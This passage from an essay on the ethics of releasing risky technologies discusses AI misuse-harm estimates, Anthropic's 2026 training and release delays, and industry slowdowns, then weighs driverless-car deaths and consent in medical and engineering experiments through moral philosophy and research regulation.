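The proposed limit is $1 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues took this figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risks, although the law applies it to a single incident. They concluded that, as of June 2026, public access to the most advanced models exceeded the limit and only internal use was clearly below it. Access for vetted customers might also fall below it if audits showed that the vetting and monitoring worked. To meet the limit, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

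These results depend on assumed values. The $500 billion figure comes from an earlier estimate that ranged from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the 60% comes from the simulated attacks. Anterola and colleagues chose nearly everything else themselves, including how many more attacks there would be and how much each form of release reduces exposure. They present the calculation as an illustration and say it should not decide any release. The conclusion about public access is the most robust, because even the lowest baseline gives $13.6 billion of added harm. But an increase of $68 billion would be hard to detect in a total that is uncertain by a factor of ten, so the estimate will be hard to correct from experience.

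Some of the assumptions make the estimate too high and others make it too low. Anterola and colleagues leave out the help that AI gives to defenders, but even if this help cancelled all the added harm from phishing, fraud and other less sophisticated crime, about $18 billion would remain. But they apply the higher success rate only to the extra attacks. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, that would add another $20 billion for this kind of attack alone.

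By the same method, an older model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year, nearly fifty times the limit. The method therefore does not show that Mythos is the point at which public access became too dangerous. If attackers can already use the older model, the marginal risk of releasing Mythos over that baseline is about $18 billion, still well above the limit.

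The total is also a poor measure of catastrophic harm. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from the less sophisticated crimes, which are numerous but individually small. Attacks on critical infrastructure and on whole countries contribute only about $0.01 billion, because Anterola and colleagues assume that the model would hardly help with them. If that assumption is wrong, the calculation misses the harm that would be hardest to recover from. They also applied the method to biological weapons but found the evidence too limited to give a number.

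### Publishing a model's weights

Anterola and colleagues count published weights as twice as dangerous as public access because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. That factor leaves out the most important difference: nobody can recall the weights. Suppose a developer finds out after three months that a model does add this much harm. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can cut off access, and the harm stops at about $17 billion. If the developer has published the weights, the harm could reach $679 billion after five years, 40 times as much. The real difference would probably be smaller, since defences improve, but it would still be much more than a factor of two.

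Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, so researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission, and users can keep it if the company closes or changes its terms. Publishing weights adds less risk when equally capable ones are already available. This is a reason to be most cautious with the first model at each new level of ability, because publishing its weights removes everyone's option to wait.

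A developer can lose control of weights it never intended to publish. Internal use looks like the safest form of release in the table only because Anterola and colleagues assume that almost nobody would steal the model or misuse it from inside the company. If someone did steal it, internal use would become nearly as dangerous as the most dangerous form of release.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

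On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions and values. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

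Amodei also disclosed a separate decision to pause the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

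Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports delaying both release and training. Anthropic can release a model later if its filters improve, but it cannot undo an attack that better filters would have stopped. Delaying training keeps open the earlier choice of whether to create a model that could be stolen.

Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had previously held back Mythos for four months. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路*, adds that Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February and at first gave it only to a few partners, who used it to test and strengthen their defences. The public got access in June, when the safeguards were ready. Amodei argued that the four months gave many companies time to prepare. If so, waiting did more than postpone the harm, because those companies were better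 protected when the model came out.

### Does it help if one developer waits?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, at most about 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. One reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

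Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the practice continued while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait in the title is the shortest that Amodei proposes for the whole industry. These waits delay progress only modestly because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's.

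Even 126 days is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, judges in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the new promises amount to slowing down to 85 kilometres an hour.

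The estimate of two to three days concerns only when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but Anthropic delayed its training mainly to make its own model safer and harder to steal. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If one developer eliminates its own risk, the chance falls to 7.8%, even if the other four don't slow down. One developer's caution can therefore remove about a fifth of the risk, but it can't make the total risk small.

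One developer's delay helps less against deliberate misuse, because attackers can switch to another company's model. If a developer is three months ahead of its rivals and holds its model back for four, it gives the world at most three extra months to prepare. According to Amodei's essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

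Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that other companies will copy a careful one, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A company that holds back also gives its rivals no excuse to lower their standards, which matters when policies such as OpenAI's competitor clause tie one developer's safeguards to another's. Waiting may also cost less than companies fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the pause, although one morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a longer delay.

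Many people in the industry doubt that setting an example is enough. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all held back, but each has a reason to continue whatever the others do.

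Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, and he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research now while governments try to negotiate one. Delays by a few American companies might be enough if Amodei is right, but they are useful mainly as practice if Lifland is.

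Each participant in a joint slowdown would need to know that the others had slowed down too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators can check whether Anthropic is keeping its promises, but its rivals would also have to admit evaluators before anyone could rely on a shared delay.

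## Why fewer deaths in total may not be enough

Ordinary road crashes happen one at a time, and a regulator who has licensed the wrong car can still take it off the road. Early release looks easiest to justify here, because total deaths will fall if driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. But some of the people they kill would otherwise have lived.

Suppose that road crashes kill 100 people a year in a region of one million, which is close to the American rate, and that driverless cars reduce the number to 80. Fifty of those 80 would have died under human driving too, perhaps in some other crash, but 30 would have lived. The cars have saved 50 people and killed 30 others, for a net gain of 20 lives. In *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier*, Lin (2013), a philosopher, gives a larger example in which driverless cars halve America's 32,000 yearly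 road deaths by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others. Lin finds the trade troubling even though it spares a net 16,000 lives.

Usually nobody could say which of the 80 belong to the 30, but occasionally it is fairly clear. In 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went under a truck crossing the road, killing the man in the driver's seat. Lin argues in *Tesla Autopilot Crash* that a person driving the car himself would have seen the truck and braked or swerved.

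### Counting lives

Consequentialists, who judge an action by its results, count the 20 and approve. They also have to approve of Lin's hardest case, in which the cars save all 32,000 people who would have died but kill 31,000 others. Lin expects most people to hesitate at that, even though 1,000 fewer people die. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, presented a similar dilemma to his audiences and found them largely unconcerned as long as the cars saved more people than they killed.

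One compromise is to require that the cars save at least twice as many people as they newly kill. The cars in the example would fail because they save 50 people and kill 30. Lin objects that any such ratio is arbitrary. The two-to-one rule would also forbid measures that hardly anyone thinks wrong, because almost any change to traffic changes who gets killed. Suppose a lower speed limit cuts deaths from 100 to 80 but shifts the timing of every journey, so that none of the victims are the same. It saves 100 people and kills 80 others, and to pass the rule it would have to cut deaths in half. So the change of victims can't be what makes deploying the cars wrong. If the 30 have a complaint, it must be about what somebody did to them or the risk they had to run.

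Consequentialists should still ask what else could have reduced the 100 deaths. Streetsblog USA's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) criticizes Americans for treating any fall in road deaths as a gain. It considers a dilemma in which a driverless car must hit either a cyclist or an oncoming car, and points out that a bicycle lane with a physical barrier would remove the choice. If such lanes would reduce deaths to 70 and kill nobody new, a city that licensed the cars instead would have chosen ten more deaths. But a city can do both, so this is mainly a reason not to use the cars as an excuse for leaving the streets as they are.

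### Killing people and changing their risk

Many people believe that killing is worse than letting someone die. A surgeon may not kill one patient to give her organs to five others, even though four more people would live. If the maker of the cars kills the 30, saving the 50 may not excuse those deaths. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, agree that this objection would be very powerful if it applied, because they think a liberal state may not violate one person's fundamental rights to benefit any number of others.

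The distinction between killing and letting die is hard to apply here. If the cars are at fault in every crash, their maker arguably kills all 80 people, since killing someone who would soon have died in another crash is still killing. Under human driving, many separate drivers cause the 100 deaths, and the company only allows them. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, observe that cars running the same software in effect have the same driver, so one engineering team is responsible for all their crashes. A company that refused on principle to cause any death could never sell such a car, however safe it was. A regulator, by contrast, only allows deaths, whether 100 or 80, so the distinction gives it little reason to prefer the 100.

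A right not to be killed can't be a right against every risk of being killed. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) gives the example that one person is allowed to drive in a town where another lives, even though this makes him more likely to kill her. It is unclear what would justify limiting the right to risks above some probability. Hansson cites Robert Nozick's argument that people who believe in rights recognise no similar minimum for harms, since stealing a penny violates the owner's rights just as stealing a fortune does.

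Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin avoid the problem by asking what was in each person's interest when the decision was made. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is safer than going by boat, a friend who recommends the plane has given good advice, even if the plane crashes. Glued-in windscreens make cars safer, though one may occasionally delay a rescue so long that the victim bleeds to death. In the example, everyone's yearly chance of dying on the road falls from 100 in a million to 80 in a million, including that of the 30. Nobody has sacrificed them, because before the crashes the cars were the better choice for them too.

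This is a good answer for as long as everyone's risk really does fall.

### Judging prospects or judging outcomes

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an action is right if it is justifiable to every person it affects. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time and never adds them together, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. Contractualists disagree about whether to measure a complaint before or after anyone knows who has been hurt.

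Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, a view called ex ante contractualism. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The second vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the first, so a doctor with a single patient would choose it. Frick thinks a doctor with a million patients should do the same, because she can tell each child that she did what was best for that child.

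Ex post contractualists look instead at the complaints people will have once the harm has happened. Some child will almost certainly die from the second vaccine, and her complaint will be stronger than that of any child with a paralysed leg, so they choose the first vaccine. The trouble with this view is that it forbids too much. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that it would ban air travel unless people injured by falling debris received enough compensation, because debris from planes will sooner or later injure somebody on the ground.

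Driverless cars are an easier case for ex post contractualists than vaccines or planes, because people die whether or not the cars are allowed. One of the 30 can say that she would have lived if people had gone on driving. If the state bans the cars, one of the 50 can say that she would have lived with them. The two complaints are equally strong, and a contractualist who breaks ties by counting lives will choose the cars. Ex ante and ex post contractualists disagree when the benefit is smaller than a life. Suppose that the cars killed one extra person a year, saved nobody, and gave everyone else a free hour a day. Judged beforehand, the free time is worth an extra risk of one in a million. Judged afterwards, one person has died so that others could have more free time. Anyone who defends cars that are slightly worse than human drivers because they are convenient is therefore relying on something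 like Frick's view.

Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. Imagine that a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the one weak box, which will kill the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, which will disfigure the people inside but leave them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one in 26 chance of being in the weak one, so each can expect a life worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then permits the killing, though the only change is that nobody can see in.

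Something similar could happen with cars. Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse, in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, mention a study suggesting that driverless systems of 2018 were worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. A company that never checked for this might sincerely believe that everyone's risk had fallen. If it checked, it might find that the risk had risen for some people, who would then have a much stronger complaint. Frick's partial reply, as Rüger reports it, is that ignorance excuses a decision only within justifiable limits on what people could be expected to spend on finding out. A company that skipped a cheap test therefore can't defend its decision by citing the average risk. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would discount a complaint only by the objective risk, whatever anyone knew about it. On that view, a pedestrian whom the sensors were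 always going to miss presumably has a strong complaint even if no test could have revealed the problem.

Endörfer raises a different difficulty. Suppose that ten million people live under flight paths, that each has a one in a million chance of being injured by falling debris, and that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. Before anyone is hit, 50 cents is worth exactly as much to each person as a promise of $500,000 if they are hit, so an ex ante contractualist has no ground for preferring the promise. But it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that his 50 cents had already compensated him. A lower risk may justify releasing the cars to the 30 and still not be everything they are owed. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, therefore proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

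### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what could override it. It isn't enough that the total benefits exceed the total risks, because then one person could be endangered entirely for someone else's benefit. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it is too strict. That rule would stop all traffic, since a stranger's drive across Stockholm does nothing for the people he passes.

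Hansson considers the whole pattern of risks that people impose on one another. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but they all benefit from being allowed to drive. A woman may live beside a factory whose products she never buys, while someone else lives beside the factory that makes the things she does buy. Such exchanges must leave her better off, but Hansson also requires them to be fair, because a society could give all its dangerous work to one class and still leave that class slightly better off than it would be with no society at all. The final rule therefore permits putting someone at risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" from which she benefits.

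The cars in the example probably pass this test. Everyone's risk falls by the same amount, so each person benefits and no one is put at greater risk for the sake of others. On this view, saving the 20 lives matters because it results from slightly improving the prospects of each of a million people.

### When pedestrians bear the risk

In a variation of the example, total deaths still fall from 100 to 80, but deaths inside cars fall from 80 to 50 while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. Nine in ten people ride in cars and the rest never do, but everyone walks about equally.

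| | Deaths, human driving | Deaths, driverless cars | Yearly risk per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 people who ride and walk | 98 | 77 | falls from 109 to 86 |
| 100,000 people who only walk | 2 | 3 | rises from 20 to 30 |
| Everyone | 100 | 80 | falls from 100 to 80 |

Consequentialists reach the same verdict as before because there are still 20 fewer deaths. Ex post contractualists can still choose the option with fewer deaths, since someone dies under either option. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin have to reconsider their defence, because it worked only if no identifiable group's risk went up. They say that a group whose risk does go up could pose "a major ethical problem".

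The ex ante contractualist can no longer tell each person that the cars were in her interest, so he has to compare complaints. Each person who only walks objects to an extra risk of 10 in a million. If the state banned the cars, each rider could object to missing out on a risk reduction of 23 in a million. The riders' complaint is stronger, so selling the cars is still permissible. But suppose the added danger fell only on the walkers and came to 40 in a million, or four extra deaths a year. The riders' risk would then fall by about 33 in a million, so the walkers would have the stronger complaint and the cars would be unacceptable, even though total deaths would fall to 74.

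Hansson's verdict changes most clearly. The walkers run a higher risk and get nothing for it, so the exchange is unfair unless they gain in some other way, perhaps through driverless buses or better crossings. Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a factory. A repairman could stop the leak, but he would run a 90% risk of dying. Otherwise the managers must vent the gas, exposing each of 10,000 neighbours to a one in 1,000 risk of death. Sending him would cause 0.9 deaths on average and venting would cause ten, yet Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to send him. One might reply that the walkers' case is weaker, since their extra risk is ten in a million rather than 90%. The example shows that the way a risk is spread can matter, but not that it matters enough to outweigh 20 lives when the extra risk is so small.

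The rise in pedestrian deaths also depends partly on how the cars are designed. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that driverless cars distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies. A car that leaves more room for an oncoming truck, for example, leaves less for the cyclist on its other side. Singer and Tse expect buyers in an unregulated market to choose cars that protect passengers at the expense of people outside, and they want regulators to require impartiality. If a different setting would have prevented the extra ten pedestrian deaths with little added risk to passengers, the company can't defend those deaths by pointing to the lower total.

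People who ride in driverless cars must also justify that choice. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, hold that people must avoid a means of travel that is significantly more dangerous to others if an equally good and affordable one is available. They conclude that human driving will become wrong once driverless cars are safer for others, and they would count even a 5 or 10% difference as significant. By the same principle, it would be wrong to ride in driverless cars if they protected their passengers but were more dangerous to everyone else.

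### Release below human level

So far the cars have reduced total deaths from the start. Suppose instead that early cars would raise deaths from 100 a year to 120 for three years, and that the experience would then bring them down to 80. Without early release, deaths would stay at 100 a year for ten years before falling to 80. Over the decade, 920 people die with early release and 1,000 without it.

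Singer and Tse write in their 2023 article that "it could be argued" that releasing driverless cars now is justified, even if they are less safe than the average driver, because it will save many more lives in the long run. They don't say whether they accept the argument. Sparrow and Howard reject its conclusion and hold that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers. They argue that people have only a weak right to endanger others without their consent, and that the public accepts the risks of driving because it needs to get around. Support for drunk-driving laws suggests that the public does not accept risks beyond what that need requires, and a car that drives worse than a sober person adds such a risk.

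Sparrow and Howard's argument about consequentialists is weaker. They say that consequentialists should want driverless cars introduced as soon as this would reduce road deaths, and take that to mean as soon as the cars are safer than the average driver. But an earlier introduction can reduce total deaths if early use makes the cars improve faster. In the example, introducing them at 120 deaths a year reduces the total for the decade. A consequentialist can reject early release only by doubting the forecast, which is often reasonable. Suppose developers might learn nothing from early release, and would then withdraw the cars after three years. Failure would mean 60 extra deaths and success 80 fewer, so early release would reduce expected deaths only if the chance of success were above about 43%.

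On other views, the answer depends on who receives the benefit. Someone who lives in the region for the whole decade faces a total risk of 920 in a million instead of 1,000, and is better off overall after the sixth year. Someone who moves away after three years has faced an extra risk of 60 in a million and received no benefit. Someone who arrives in the fourth year gains the most, with a risk 140 in a million lower by the end of the decade and no exposure to the early danger. Hansson would presumably ask what the newcomers had done in return. The exchange might be fair if other regions took turns testing other things, but a company that always tested in the same city could not claim this.

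### Are the early victims used?

Kant held that nobody should treat another person merely as a means. In the original example, the 30 are not a means to anything, because their deaths do nothing to save the 50 and the company would be glad if they all survived.

Releasing the cars early in order to learn from them comes closer to using people. The company puts them on the road partly to see what goes wrong, so it uses everyone nearby as a test subject, including those who are never hurt. Whether it also uses the deaths depends on how it learns. If engineers can find the faults from near misses and sudden stops, the plan would work just as well with no deaths, and any that occur are side effects. If they can find a fault only by counting victims, the deaths provide the information the release is meant to produce. That is harder to justify to the victims, especially when they never agreed to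 take part. The company therefore also has a duty to learn as much as it can from events in which nobody is hurt before it relies on injuries and deaths.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

Most people seem to want more than a small net gain. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people about traffic risks of different sizes. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), the respondents, all from the Chinese city of Tianjin, rated each risk on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept", for either a human-driven or a self-driving car. The researchers found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally acceptable. In the example, that would mean 20 to 25 deaths a year instead of 80.

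Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tried to explain such demands. In three studies with 4,566 participants, they found two psychological biases. People wanted a driverless car to be safer than a human driving them, and they overestimated their own safety as drivers. The safer they thought they were, the more safety they required. Both biases proved hard to correct. Shariff and colleagues warn that these biases could substantially delay a technology that saves lives, and suggest that its advocates may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

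Even a perfectly accurate account of what people want would leave open whether they have good reasons for it.

### Which reasons justify a margin?

A driver's overrating of her own skill does not justify a margin, but a driver who really is careful has reason to want one. There may be many such drivers, because a small share of drivers causes most fatal crashes. If nine drivers in ten have half the average risk and the tenth has five and a half times the average, a car that is 20% safer than average is 60% more dangerous than most drivers. To leave them no worse off, the car would have to be twice as safe as the average driver, which corresponds to 50 deaths in the example.

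Sparrow and Howard think that Kantians might for this reason oppose driverless cars until they are safer than most drivers, or even than the best. But a careful driver can decline to ride in one, and she still benefits if the reckless tenth switch to driverless cars. So her reason for wanting a wider margin supports letting her keep driving, but it does little to justify stopping other people from buying the car. Loss of control can be treated the same way. It matters to people who would otherwise be driving, but bus passengers and pedestrians never had that control.

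Uncertainty about the figures is a reason to require a safety margin for everyone. Hansson notes that experts have been wrong before, and that for non-experts the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose the best estimate is 80 deaths, compared with 100 from human driving, but there is a one in five chance that the true number is 200. The average is then 104, which is worse than human driving. With the same chance of 200 deaths, the best estimate would have to be below 75 to make release worthwhile. The margin should shrink as evidence accumulates, and a fleet with hundreds of millions of recorded miles needs a much smaller one than a new fleet.

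Together, the two reasons can lead people to demand a surprisingly high level of safety. If a careful driver needs the average to be below 50, and thinks there is a 15% chance that the true number is 200, she should want an estimate below about 24. That is roughly four times as safe as human driving, close to what people in Tianjin asked for. Their demand could therefore be a sensible response to an unfamiliar car, though the survey doesn't show that they reasoned this way. If the law required this level of safety before release, each year of holding back a car that would reduce deaths from 100 to 80 would mean 20 more deaths. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, likewise warn that a low tolerance for driverless accidents may delay systems that would make the roads much safer.

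New kinds of error are harder to quantify. The World Economic Forum's *AI’s trolley problem can lead us to surprising conclusions* (2022) describes how an Uber test car misclassified a pedestrian with a bicycle as a car and predicted that she would be moving faster. It suggests that the difference between human and machine mistakes makes the public less willing to accept deaths. Although a strange death is no worse for the victim than a familiar one, people protect themselves by predicting what drivers will do, often from a glance or a gesture, and they can't do that with a machine whose mistakes they don't understand. A strange crash may also be the first sign of a fault that all the cars share. Both problems are reasons to find and repair that particular fault, and to keep the cars away from places where it is likely to recur, because making the cars 20% safer at something else would not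 address either problem.

Uncertainty about who is responsible for a death is not a reason to require a margin. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider holding users responsible for failing to step in. But German cars had only about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, and they doubt that anyone could stay alert for so long with nothing to do. They argue that blaming a user who never had a real chance to prevent a death would be a form of defamation. They find it more plausible that everyone who uses the cars should share the costs of accidents, through a tax or compulsory insurance. Before release, lawmakers can decide who is responsible, whether the cars cause 80 deaths or 20. If they don't, the family of someone who dies will have the same difficulty in either case.

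## Consent of the people exposed to the risk

A company that releases an immature system partly to learn from it makes the people nearby its test subjects, and most of them never agreed to take part. Medical researchers, by contrast, generally need each participant's informed consent, meaning that the person understands the risks and freely accepts them, and an independent committee must approve the study before it starts. *Entering the Social Experiment* (Fisher and Lightner, 2009) traces these rules from the Nuremberg Code, a response to German and Japanese experiments during the Second World War, to a 1974 American law that followed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated.

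### Equipoise

An ethical trial needs both consent and equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. A doctor who knows that one treatment is better should not offer her patients random assignment between it and a worse one, even if they would accept.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argues that a trial needs only "clinical equipoise", an honest disagreement among expert clinicians about which treatment is better. Requiring perfectly balanced evidence would rule out almost all trials, because whoever designs a trial of a new drug usually suspects that it works, and the first few results will tip the balance. Under Freedman's standard, a doctor who prefers the new drug may still enrol patients if she accepts that competent colleagues prefer the old one, though she may have to tell patients what she thinks. The trial must also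 be good enough that its result should settle the disagreement. Freedman rejects the suggestion that patients might accept slightly worse treatment so that medicine can learn something.

Some arguments for early release would fail this test. If experts agree that a driverless car is worse than a human driver, there is no equipoise, however much the car might improve later. Most software updates would also fail, because their developers seldom say what question a release is meant to settle. It would be odd if people who never volunteered were entitled to less protection than trial volunteers, even though equipoise rests on a doctor's duty to give each patient the best available treatment, and a car maker has no such duty to a pedestrian.

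### When patients cannot be asked

A patient who has stopped breathing can't consent to a trial, but emergency treatment would not improve if researchers could never study such patients. The Food and Drug Administration's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) therefore created a "narrow exception" to the requirement for informed consent. Under eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the exception applies only if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial might benefit the patients themselves. The treatment must also be needed before anyone can reach a person entitled to consent for them, and there must be no reasonable way to identify the patients in advance.

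Other safeguards then replace consent:

- The researchers consult representatives of the communities that the patients will come from.
- They publish the plan, its risks and its expected benefits beforehand, and the results afterwards.
- An independent committee monitors the data.
- The researchers try to reach a representative who can consent or, failing that, a relative who can object.
- They tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as they can, and the patient can leave it without penalty.

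Lewis, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice*, describe how this worked in a trial comparing two common sedatives in 2,365 critically ill adults who needed a breathing tube. The researchers surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms, held nine town halls and ran advertisements that people viewed more than 1.2 million times. Anyone who objected could ask for a bracelet to show doctors that they had opted out. The local work took an average of 139 staff hours and about $18,822 per site, which would be a small expense for a company launching a robotaxi service.

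In that survey, 92% of people either agreed with doing the trial without consent or were indifferent, so the figure doesn't show how many approved. In a survey of 1,000 Canadians about alternatives to ordinary consent in emergency research, 40% found them acceptable, 36% said it would depend on matters such as the risk, and 23% were opposed (*Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials*). People who have been through such a trial may be more favourable. In *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, 81% of patients and relatives from a resuscitation trial were positive, but only about 32 people answered.

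Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* says that under the emergency rule the community in essence "consents". This overstates the community's role, because the researchers only have to consult it. The review board decides, and it could approve a trial that many of the people consulted disliked.

As with emergency patients, nobody can identify beforehand the pedestrians a robotaxi will hit. But pedestrians are not in mortal danger that the robotaxi might save them from, so the exception would not cover them. A different American rule comes closer. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (Largent, Joffe and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers may do without consent if a study adds no more than minimal risk, would be impracticable otherwise, and does not violate the participants' rights and welfare. Minimal risk means roughly the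 risk of daily life, which includes crossing a street. A car that hits fewer people than human drivers do would probably qualify. Even a somewhat worse car might, because the added risk to any one pedestrian would be tiny. The rule limits the risk to each participant rather than the total, which is reasonable for a trial with a few thousand people but much less so for a system that millions encounter every day.

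### Releasing a technology as an experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* that engineering is an experiment on society. In a later edition, which Fisher and Lightner quote, they wrote that the experiment "is performed on persons, not on inanimate objects". Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers need the informed consent of the people affected and should advise them as a responsible doctor advises a patient about side effects.

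*Society as a laboratory* (Krohn and Weyer, 1994) explains why consent matters more outside a laboratory. Society accepts scientists' mistakes because the laboratory is supposed to contain them. When researchers can learn something only by putting a technology into use, the public bears the risk of their being wrong. In 1948, as farmers and households were starting to use the insecticide DDT, the American Medical Association warned that its chronic effects were "entirely unexplored". Researchers gradually found that it built up in women's body fat and passed to their newborn children.

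Krohn and Weyer count a risky release as an experiment only if it involves hypotheses about what will happen, a way to observe it, and an organised research process. A company that releases a product and never looks at the results puts other people at risk without experimenting on them. But a company that defends an early release by what it will learn is describing an experiment, so it can't dismiss the question of consent without giving up that defence.

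### Why individual consent fails

Van de Poel agrees that new technologies are experiments but argues that individual consent can't be the test for them, partly because everyone affected would have a veto, however large the benefit to others. A patient who refuses to join a drug trial stops only her own participation, but a robotaxi service can't exempt one pedestrian from the traffic, so requiring everyone's consent would let one person block the service. In a city of 800,000 people, even if each resident had only a one in 100,000 chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000.

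Van de Poel's other reason is that the information people would need may not exist. In 1975 a worker looking for leaks with a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Krohn and Weyer note that a major reactor safety study of the time had not considered cable fires as a possible cause of a major accident. Nobody could have told the plant's neighbours about this risk, because the experts had not thought of it.

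The second reason is weaker than the first. The first people to take a new drug also face effects that nobody can list, and they can validly agree to that if the researchers admit what they don't know. Missing information therefore makes candour more important, but it doesn't rule out consent. The veto would still be a problem if everyone were fully informed.

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, adds that people seldom dispute the purpose of medicine. Someone who goes to a doctor wants to get well, so the consent form can concentrate on the risks. People often do dispute the purpose of a technology. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, objected that the masts served only "luxury". Residents asked about robotaxis might want to discuss whether the city needs better buses instead. Asveld recommends a wider debate about technology than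 about medical treatment, but less power for any one person to decide the outcome.

### Consent by a representative group

Martin and Schinzinger anticipated that engineers can't always readily identify the people affected. They proposed that engineers in those cases publish in plain language what a rational person would need to know. A group representing people "of like interests, concerns, and exposure to risk" could then consent for everyone.

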